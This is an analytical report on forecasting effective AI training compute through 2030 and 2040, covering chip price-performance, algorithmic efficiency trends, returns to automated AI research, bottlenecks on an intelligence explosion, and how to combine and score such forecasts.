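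Estimates of how fast the price per token falls vary even more. In earlier work, Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the AI market from 21,024 posted prices covering 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, roughly halving each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because token use by reasoning models grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which probably explains much of the difference between their estimates. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out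 those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the index's trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the measured decline.

### Cheaper copies and new abilities

Much of the fall in cost probably comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Small models trained this way improve as the largest models improve. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about 3-fold a year.

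Distillation doesn't give a developer the same advantage at the frontier. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then distills it into a small model that performs as well after only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual accounting, the compute-equivalent gain is 33-fold. The formula for effective compute would then wrongly imply that another 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a model as good as one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Distillation can't produce that model because no teacher of that quality exists. Even the small model took 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP to create, counting the training of its teacher.

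Forecasting new abilities requires estimating how much a leading model would improve if its training compute stayed the same. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would account for 0.3 of that 0.55, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. This estimate is a better guide to the frontier than any price trend because it excludes distilled models.

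New abilities also tend to start out expensive. In their price study, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. About half of the progress they measured on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per question. If a task costs $1,000 when a model can first do it, and the price then falls at the average rate of 13-fold a year, it costs $77 after one year and $6 after two. A forecast of the task's cost in 2030 therefore depends mostly on when a model can first do it, which the price trend does not predict.

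## Projecting algorithms to 2030 and 2040

If training methods keep improving 3-fold a year, one operation in 2030 will do as much as about 240 operations did in 2025, and one in 2040 will do as much as about 14 million. The 2030 figure is plausible, but reaching the 2040 figure would probably require AI systems to do most AI research, because the research effort needed would outgrow the supply of people long before then.

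### Matching a 2025 model with less compute

One way to test a growth rate is to apply it to an existing model. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match Grok 4 in later years, and how large the matching 2040 model would be if trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed in 2030 | FLOP needed in 2040 | Parameters of the 2040 copy |
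|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 billion |
| 3-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 540 million |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the 2040 run would take about ten hours on one 2025 chip that achieves 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in practice. At 10-fold a year, it would take half a millisecond. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters needs four times as many operations to produce a single token as that entire half-millisecond run.

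The 10-fold result for 2040 is impossible for a general-purpose model. At two bytes each, 65,000 parameters hold 130 kilobytes, about as much as 22,000 words of plain text. No training method could fit Grok 4's information on law, medicine and programming into that space. A model could look up facts in a database, but it would still have to learn to read and reason from about 1.3 million tokens, roughly ten novels. The 3-fold result looks very hard to achieve, but a 540-million-parameter model holds about a gigabyte, so the same argument doesn't rule it out.

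The compute needed to match a fixed model could keep falling 10-fold a year until 2030, when the training run would still take one chip about two months, but it can't keep falling that fast until 2040.

A method can save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, so the test doesn't limit how good the best models can become. In 2040, a developer with 10³⁰ FLOP might get results that would have taken 10³⁷ FLOP with 2025 methods, even if matching Grok 4 still took much more than 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

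Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a 14-million-fold gain in effective compute would make errors only about 13 times rarer. The same paper shows that whether models trained on a fixed budget catch up with the leaders depends on the measure, so forecasts need to specify one. These models eventually draw level on a score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the longest task a model can finish.

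### How algorithms have improved outside AI

Language models have too short a history to show how algorithms improve over fifteen years, but other kinds of software have longer records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and about half of that came from hardware. Go programs showed a similar split. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) gives computing power a somewhat larger role, attributing to it 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

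The rates in Grace's domains varied widely. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, improved 5% to 15% a year in competitions, or 2- to 8-fold over fifteen years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a method for planning and scheduling, doubled in speed every year, which would give a 33,000-fold gain over the same period. Grace warns that people noticed the mixed integer programming example because it had improved so much. Competitions are better evidence because organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

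Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by starting from textbooks. They traced 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. Just under half had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

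For the family in the middle of the ranking, the rate depended on problem size:

| Items in the problem | Median improvement a year | Gain over 15 years | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 2.4 times | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 8 times | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 41 times | 43% |

The same discovery helps more on bigger problems, much as the Transformer helps more in larger training runs. But even the 28% rate is far below any central estimate for language models. Algorithms for AI training have therefore improved unusually fast, and forecasters should expect some slowdown over fifteen years.

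Grace found fairly smooth progress on the scale of years, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements per algorithm family after the original algorithm. The difference probably comes from what they measured. A chess program has many parts, and small improvements to each add up to a smooth curve, while a textbook algorithm improves only when someone finds a better one. Training a language model also has many parts, which favors smooth progress, but two changes account for most of its measured gain since 2012. Any projection that assumes steady progress would be too low if another change as large as the Transformer came along, and could be much too high if fifteen years passed without one.

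Researchers also improved a smaller share of the known algorithm families in later decades than in the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached their mathematical limit and that researchers had made the easier discoveries in others.

Progress on one problem is a poor guide to progress across the field. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a working version of the same survey, discusses an often-quoted case in which linear optimization programs became about 1,000 times faster through better processors and a further 43,000 times faster through better algorithms. There is no evidence that this problem is typical.

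### A proven floor for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, the central operation in AI computing, now has a proven limit. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) describes how later work lowered the exponent to just above 2.37 before OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026.

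On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page proof, partly checked by computer, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower one. This disproves the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices could take almost as few steps as writing down their entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Shpilka (2026) has since written out the October method as an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

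Ignoring constant factors, for n = 10,000 the school method takes 10¹² steps, the previous best method 3 × 10⁹ and the new method 10⁹. The October result was therefore a sudden 3-fold theoretical gain after decades of slow progress. The November result rules out the further 10-fold gain that an exponent of 2 would have allowed.

Neither result is likely to speed up AI chips by 2030. An exponent describes how the work grows for very large grids, but it leaves out constant factors that can be huge. These factors are why Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors.

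Memory bandwidth would limit the gain even if the constants were small. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 needs about 2 milliseconds for the arithmetic of the school method at n = 10,000, and about 0.18 milliseconds to move the three grids in and out of memory. Eliminating the arithmetic would therefore make the job at most 11 times as fast.

The floor doesn't cap AI progress either, because it applies only to multiplying arbitrary grids exactly. Developers can change the model so that it needs fewer multiplications, smaller grids or less precise answers. Most gains in training efficiency have come from changes to the model or its training.

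### Research effort and the threshold for acceleration

Extending a past rate assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Economists' standard model of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, makes the assumption explicit:

yearly growth in efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Research effort covers people and the compute they use. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is less than 1. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. The ratio of the two, r = λ ÷ β, is called the returns to research. It says roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. While both quantities grow steadily, forecasters can estimate it from past data:

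r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Here both rates are logarithmic. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

With human researchers, progress continues at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. This could change if AI systems did all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, they could do twice as much research each time efficiency doubled. Whether progress sped up would then depend on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the last, but research is twice as fast, so the doubling takes 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling requires 2.4 times as much research and takes 19% more time. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Researchers call the accelerating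 case a software intelligence explosion.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it. The timing is sensitive to the inputs. Starting from 3-fold yearly progress, with no duplicated work, the model above takes about 1.7 years to reach ten times the initial pace if r is 1.9, and about 5 years if r is 1.2.

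Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress makes r uncertain too. If research effort tripled each year, 2-fold yearly progress implies an r of 0.63, and 10-fold progress implies 2.1. Both rates are within the reasonable range for leading models, so the historical data alone can't show whether full automation would cause acceleration.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI systems took over a growing share of AI companies' work in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% about half a year earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its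 research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Measures of output have risen less. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 4-fold, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

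The work people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work instantly. Large speedups therefore depend mostly on automating the last few tasks, and AI still fails at some of them. GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

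### Two estimates of how close the threshold is

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each improvement in AI must help researchers before progress can accelerate by itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

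r × (rise in research effort per point) × (points gained as efficiency grows) > 1

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assumed the same for efficiency. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The best models gained about 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by only about 9% per point.

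The result is a useful benchmark, but it depends heavily on r. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r would be 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the observed 9% would already exceed it. If they improved 2-fold, the threshold would be 24%. The gain per point is probably also rising, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. The simple model combines them. More efficient AI doesn't help with tasks that only people can do, and more capable AI has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so both have to improve quickly enough.

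Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023. In his main calculation, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

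Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover published estimates and the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

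### What could hold automated research back

Researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they have to test the ideas. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If the supply of chips stays fixed, adding researchers helps less and less. A common formula for combining the two is:

pace = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

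Labor and compute both start at 1, and a negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. With ρ at −0.2, unlimited labor raises the pace to at most (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for this case. With ρ at −0.5, the ceiling is 4 times the starting level. Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research.

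A software-driven explosion also depends on how informative small experiments are. The limited data that Chan and colleagues review suggest that it would not happen if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Automated researchers might avoid this constraint by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests. If they cannot, a slowdown in chip purchases would slow algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also raises this risk.

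Scale dependence creates a similar problem even if research itself needs no extra chips. If the best new methods help only in larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips limits what they can achieve. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that existing models of the explosion credit research effort with gains that partly came from larger runs, so they overstate r. He thinks these limits will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within one year at about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their compute was growing, and might look for different methods if it stopped growing.

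Some work also has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from one another's results. If coordination methods improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard model holds. If they improve more slowly, acceleration takes longer or never becomes self-sustaining. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But a training run can take three months or more, and only 20 three-month runs fit back to back in five years. Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model.

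One experiment already shows diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. This was a single run on a heavily optimized program, so better agents could quickly change the result.

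Agents may also exhaust the tasks that suit them best. If code uses a chip at 50% of its potential, no improvement can more than double its speed. If two parts of a training run each take half the compute, eliminating one only doubles overall efficiency. Automation could therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when AI can't speed up most of the remaining work.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop, found no consensus on how quickly companies would automate research or how much that would matter. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

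### Slowing, steady and accelerating research

The table gives the gain in training efficiency for leading models since 2025 under three sets of assumptions.

| Research | Assumed pace | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2-fold a year to 2030, then 1.3-fold | 32 | 440 |
| Steady | 3-fold a year throughout | 243 | 14 million |
| Accelerating | 5-fold a year to 2030, then two years at ten times the steady pace | 3,100 | 10¹³ or more |

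Research would slow if companies stopped expanding their budgets around 2030 and AI agents kept running out of improvements to find. With r at 1, research effort growing 30% a year would give the 1.3-fold pace, which is also close to the median for textbook algorithms on the largest problems. Warning signs would include flat spending on experiments, new models that improve only when developers use more compute, and NanoGPT records that arrive more slowly despite heavier use of agents.

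Sustaining 3-fold annual progress would require research effort to keep growing. With r at 1, a company with 1,000 researchers in 2025 would need the equivalent of 243,000 by 2030 and 14 billion by 2040, with compute for experiments growing in proportion. Even with r at 1.9, it would need nearly 6 million by 2040. People can't supply that much effort, so a forecast of steady 3-fold annual progress through the 2030s assumes that AI does nearly all the research and that its help only just offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, the automated share of research should rise while the rate of efficiency gains stays the same, even though that would look disappointing.

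Acceleration requires returns above 1, nearly complete automation and small experiments that predict large-scale results. At ten times the steady pace, two years would bring as much progress as twenty, a 3.5-billion-fold gain. The 10¹³ figure only illustrates how far a short burst could move the forecast, since nobody knows when the burst would begin or what would stop it. A 10¹³-fold increase in effective compute would make errors about 100 times rarer, by the rule that they halve with each 90-fold increase.

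The steady case is the best starting point for 2030, although a steady rate of 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold would raise the gain from 243-fold to about 3,100-fold. For 2040, the cases differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, and historical data can't narrow that range much.

New measurements from AI companies could narrow this uncertainty. Early signs of acceleration would include a productivity gain above 15% for each point on the capabilities index and agents that keep finding improvements well beyond the first few thousand dollars of spending. The clearest sign would be efficiency gains that speed up from one year to the next while training compute stays the same. Companies could test for this by training models with old and new methods at several scales each year. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on the pace of efficiency gains, the share of research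 that AI contributes, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor.

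## Combining the trends into a forecast that can be scored

At median chip progress, a dollar spent on AI training in 2030 will buy between about 240 and 740,000 times as much effective compute as a dollar spent in 2025. This range reflects only uncertainty about algorithms, and adding uncertainty about chips widens it only a little. The forecast for 2040 depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives to research slowing down or speeding up.

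### When to multiply and when to take the slowest

Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Memory and arithmetic speeds don't multiply in this way, because the slower of the two limits how fast a job runs.

Suppose a job needs 10 hours of arithmetic and 5 hours of data movement on the chips that a given budget buys. The chips do both at once, so the job takes 10 hours. Arithmetic per dollar then grows 41% a year and bandwidth per dollar 8%, the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Five years later, the same budget buys chips that need 1.8 hours for the arithmetic and 3.4 hours for the data movement, so the job takes 3.4 hours, a 2.9-fold speedup. Extrapolating the arithmetic trend alone would have given 5.6-fold, and multiplying the two gains would have given 8.2-fold. Arithmetic takes longer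 than data movement for the first two and a half years, so a trend fitted to those years would miss the later slowdown.

Limits on the largest training run also combine this way, since a run needs enough power, chips, data and time. If each of the four has an 80% chance of being sufficient, and the chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four are sufficient.

### Counting the same gain twice

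The most common mistake is to multiply a trend by another trend that it already includes. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips are one reason for the fall, so a forecaster who multiplies 13 by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance counts the cheaper chips twice. After five years, the forecast reduction in cost is about seven times too large.

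Growth in training compute also already includes the gains from better chips, so multiplying it by price-performance would count those gains twice. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. A forecaster can start from training costs and multiply by price-performance, or start from training compute and leave price-performance out.

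### A worked example for 2030

The random-walk forecast gives a median 7.4-fold gain in price-performance from 2025 to 2030. The table combines it with three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain from algorithms over five years | Effective compute per dollar, 2030 ÷ 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 | 240 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 1,800 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 740,000 |

The 90% range for chips runs from 1.4 to 40 times, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. If 2-fold to 10-fold a year is treated as a 90% range for algorithms, it covers 3.5 orders of magnitude over five years. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

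combined width = √(1.5² + 3.5²) = 3.8 orders of magnitude

Perfect knowledge of algorithmic progress would narrow the range from 3.8 to 1.5, whereas perfect knowledge of future chips would narrow it only to 3.5. A forecaster trying to improve this estimate should therefore spend most of their time on algorithms.

### Inputs that move together

When a forecast includes minimums, ceilings or lopsided ranges, simulation is easier than a formula. The forecaster draws a value for each input at random from its range, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results gives the quantiles. For example, 10% of the results fall below the 10th percentile.

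Drawing each input separately assumes the inputs are independent, and they probably aren't. An investment boom pays for more chips, gives manufacturers more production experience and funds more research experiments, while a crash does the reverse. The inputs therefore tend to be high or low together.

Suppose the forecaster adds spending to the 2030 example, with a 90% range one order of magnitude wide. If the inputs are independent, the combined range is 3.9 orders of magnitude wide, so its top is about 8,000 times its bottom. If each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to 5.0 orders of magnitude and the ratio rises to about 110,000. The forecaster can simulate this correlation by drawing a value for the investment climate and letting it shift all three inputs.

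Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress depends very strongly on compute growth. In their model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic research, so algorithms improve in proportion to the growth in computing power. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute rises about 760,000-fold in five years. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2-fold a year, the five-year gain falls to about 14,000-fold if algorithms keep their pace, or about 870-fold if they slow down in proportion.

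Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that can succeed at month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. They showed that within two families of AI models, the length of task a model can complete rises steadily with training compute, but they did not test whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. The forecasting model also rules out AI researchers making up for scarce chips.

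Some trends are negatively correlated. In 2026, heavy spending drove up memory prices, so buyers got less for each dollar just as budgets rose. This kind of correlation narrows the range of the combined forecast.

### A mixture of scenarios for 2040

A single curve is a poor forecast for 2040, because the main possibilities are too far apart. A mixture gives each scenario its own range and a probability, or weight. The example below again measures effective compute per dollar relative to 2025, using the earlier estimates for chips and algorithms:

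limits bind: 60 × 440 = 26,000, or 4.4 orders of magnitude

trend continues: 410 × 14 million = 6 billion, or 9.8 orders

research accelerates: 410 × 10¹³ = 4 × 10¹⁵, or 15.6 orders

Suppose the 90% ranges extend 2, 3 and 4 orders of magnitude on either side of these medians. The table shows the combined forecast, in orders of magnitude, for three sets of weights.

| Limits / trend / acceleration | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
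|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 25% / 15% | 3.2 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | 3.6 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| 25% / 35% / 40% | 4.1 | 10.7 | 17.2 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability away from the "limits bind" scenario raises the median more than a thousandfold, from 5.6 to 8.8 orders of magnitude, even though the scenarios themselves stay the same. The median is unstable because it falls in the gap between two scenarios, where both have little probability. The 10th percentile hardly moves. The 90th percentile already falls within the acceleration scenario when that scenario has a weight of only 15%.

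The weights are judgments, but there are reasons to prefer some over others. The middle scenario shouldn't get most of the weight just because it extends the trend, since it requires automated research to almost exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forecasters should publish the weights with the result, so readers who disagree can substitute their own. The average is useless here, since even a 1% weight on acceleration would push it above 10¹³.

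### How three published forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends each trend unless the researchers find a clear reason for it to stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews other people's estimates and adds four scenarios from the OECD. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its forecasts from separate parts. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* drew on Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which models the chip supply chain. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later added simulations of automated research.

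| Forecast | Date | Computing power | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Largest run grows 4- to 5-fold a year, to 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030; installed total grows 2.3-fold | Progress accompanies growth in compute |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Largest run grows 125-fold or about 3,000-fold by 2030 | 2- to 6-fold a year |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025, with later updates | Installed total grows 2.25-fold a year to 2027; leading company's share also grows | Progress speeds up as AI automates research |

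The forecasts for installed chips are nearly identical and have been accurate so far. Dean multiplied 1.35-fold yearly growth in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold growth in production, and projected the equivalent of 18 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026. The difference is well within the error of the sales estimates. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, it will reach about 39 million by the end of the year, close to Dean's forecast of 40 million. Dean also expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, which was a little low for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in 2025.

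Forecasts of the largest training run look worse. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only 1.9 times Grok 4's figure from fourteen months earlier, whereas growth of 4- to 5-fold a year would have made it 5 to 6.5 times as large. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger run may exist. Money wasn't the obstacle, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending tripled. The companies may be using more of their chips for experiments and serving customers.

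Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP "by 2030" could mean by the start or the end of that year. Reaching it by the end now requires growth of about 3-fold a year, which is still plausible, while reaching it by the start requires about 4-fold.

The two figures in Bengio and colleagues' report have a similar ambiguity. Fivefold yearly growth gives 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so two extra years of growth would account for the gap between them. If the count starts from Grok 4, reaching the lower figure would take growth of about 2.6-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to the end of 2030. Reaching the higher one would take more than fivefold a year, which looks unlikely. The report's four scenarios range from stalled progress to AI that matches people at all cognitive work. It calls all of them plausible but gives them no probabilities, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Events since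 then count against a stall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions, which few forecasters do. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, with compute mostly on schedule except perhaps for the largest training run. Counting each prediction equally gave a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which the group considers less informative than ability, so it chose the lower figure. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%, but it had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so the two grades aren't directly comparable.

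Its dates for fully automated coding have been less stable. They moved three to five years later in the 2025 model, mainly because the group changed how it modeled research, not because of new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Revisions of this size show how much error a model's own simulations can leave out. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, manually moved the 2025 model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

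The main disagreement is about feedback between chips and algorithms. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' model, the AI Futures Project's simulations include cases where automated researchers keep speeding up even with a fixed supply of chips. Agreement about chips is therefore weak evidence that the combined forecasts are right.

### Writing a question that has an answer

To be scored, a forecast needs a measure, a source, a date and quantiles. The source matters because similar-sounding measures can give different growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives 3.3-fold yearly growth in total capacity since 2022, but 2.6-fold in the latest year. Growth rates also depend on how outliers are treated. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Including them would add a slowdown in 2018 and lower the growth rate after it to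 3.3-fold a year.

Here is a well-formed question about hardware:

> How many H100-equivalents will Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database show as delivered worldwide by December 31, 2030, based on its central estimate as of June 30, 2031?

Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations. It counts chips from five designers, includes chips that owners haven't yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. For the end of 2030, a forecaster might give a 10th percentile of 250 million H100-equivalents, a median of 700 million and a 90th percentile of 1.6 billion. To reach these figures from 15 million at the end of 2025, the total would have to multiply by about 1.75, 2.15 or 2.55 each year, respectively.

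A yes-or-no question can test the forecast for training runs:

> On June 30, 2031, will Epoch AI's model database list a model released by December 31, 2030, and trained with at least 10²⁹ FLOP?

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the database's definition, which includes initial training and later fine-tuning and does not adjust for number format. The question also needs a rule for what happens if companies keep this information secret. For example, it could be void if the database has no estimate for any of the three highest-scoring models on the capabilities index. Without such a rule, a "no" might only mean that companies had stopped disclosing enough to make an estimate.

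This question is badly formed:

> Will AI algorithms be 1,000 times more efficient by 2030?

It doesn't name an old method, a level of performance or a date within the year, and it doesn't say whether a small model trained on a larger one's output counts. A repaired version is:

> By December 31, 2030, will anyone publish a training log for a model that predicts a fixed set of unseen text as well as DeepSeek-V3 but was trained with at most one-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's compute and no output from other models?

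Models split text into tokens differently, so the question should measure prediction error per character. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, so the threshold requires a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. At the 2.2-fold annual rate that Gundlach estimated for better methods and data, the total gain would be only about 110-fold. A forecaster who trusts that estimate should put the probability well below 50%.

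### Updating and scoring

Forecasters should decide in advance which observations would change their minds, and by how much. Suppose spending on AI chips grows less than 20% in 2028. A forecaster might give this a 50% chance in the scenario where limits bind and a 10% chance in each of the other two. If the limits scenario starts with a weight of 40% and the others with 35% and 25%, multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling gives 77%, 13% and 10%. The median for 2040 then falls from 8.8 orders of magnitude to about 4.9.

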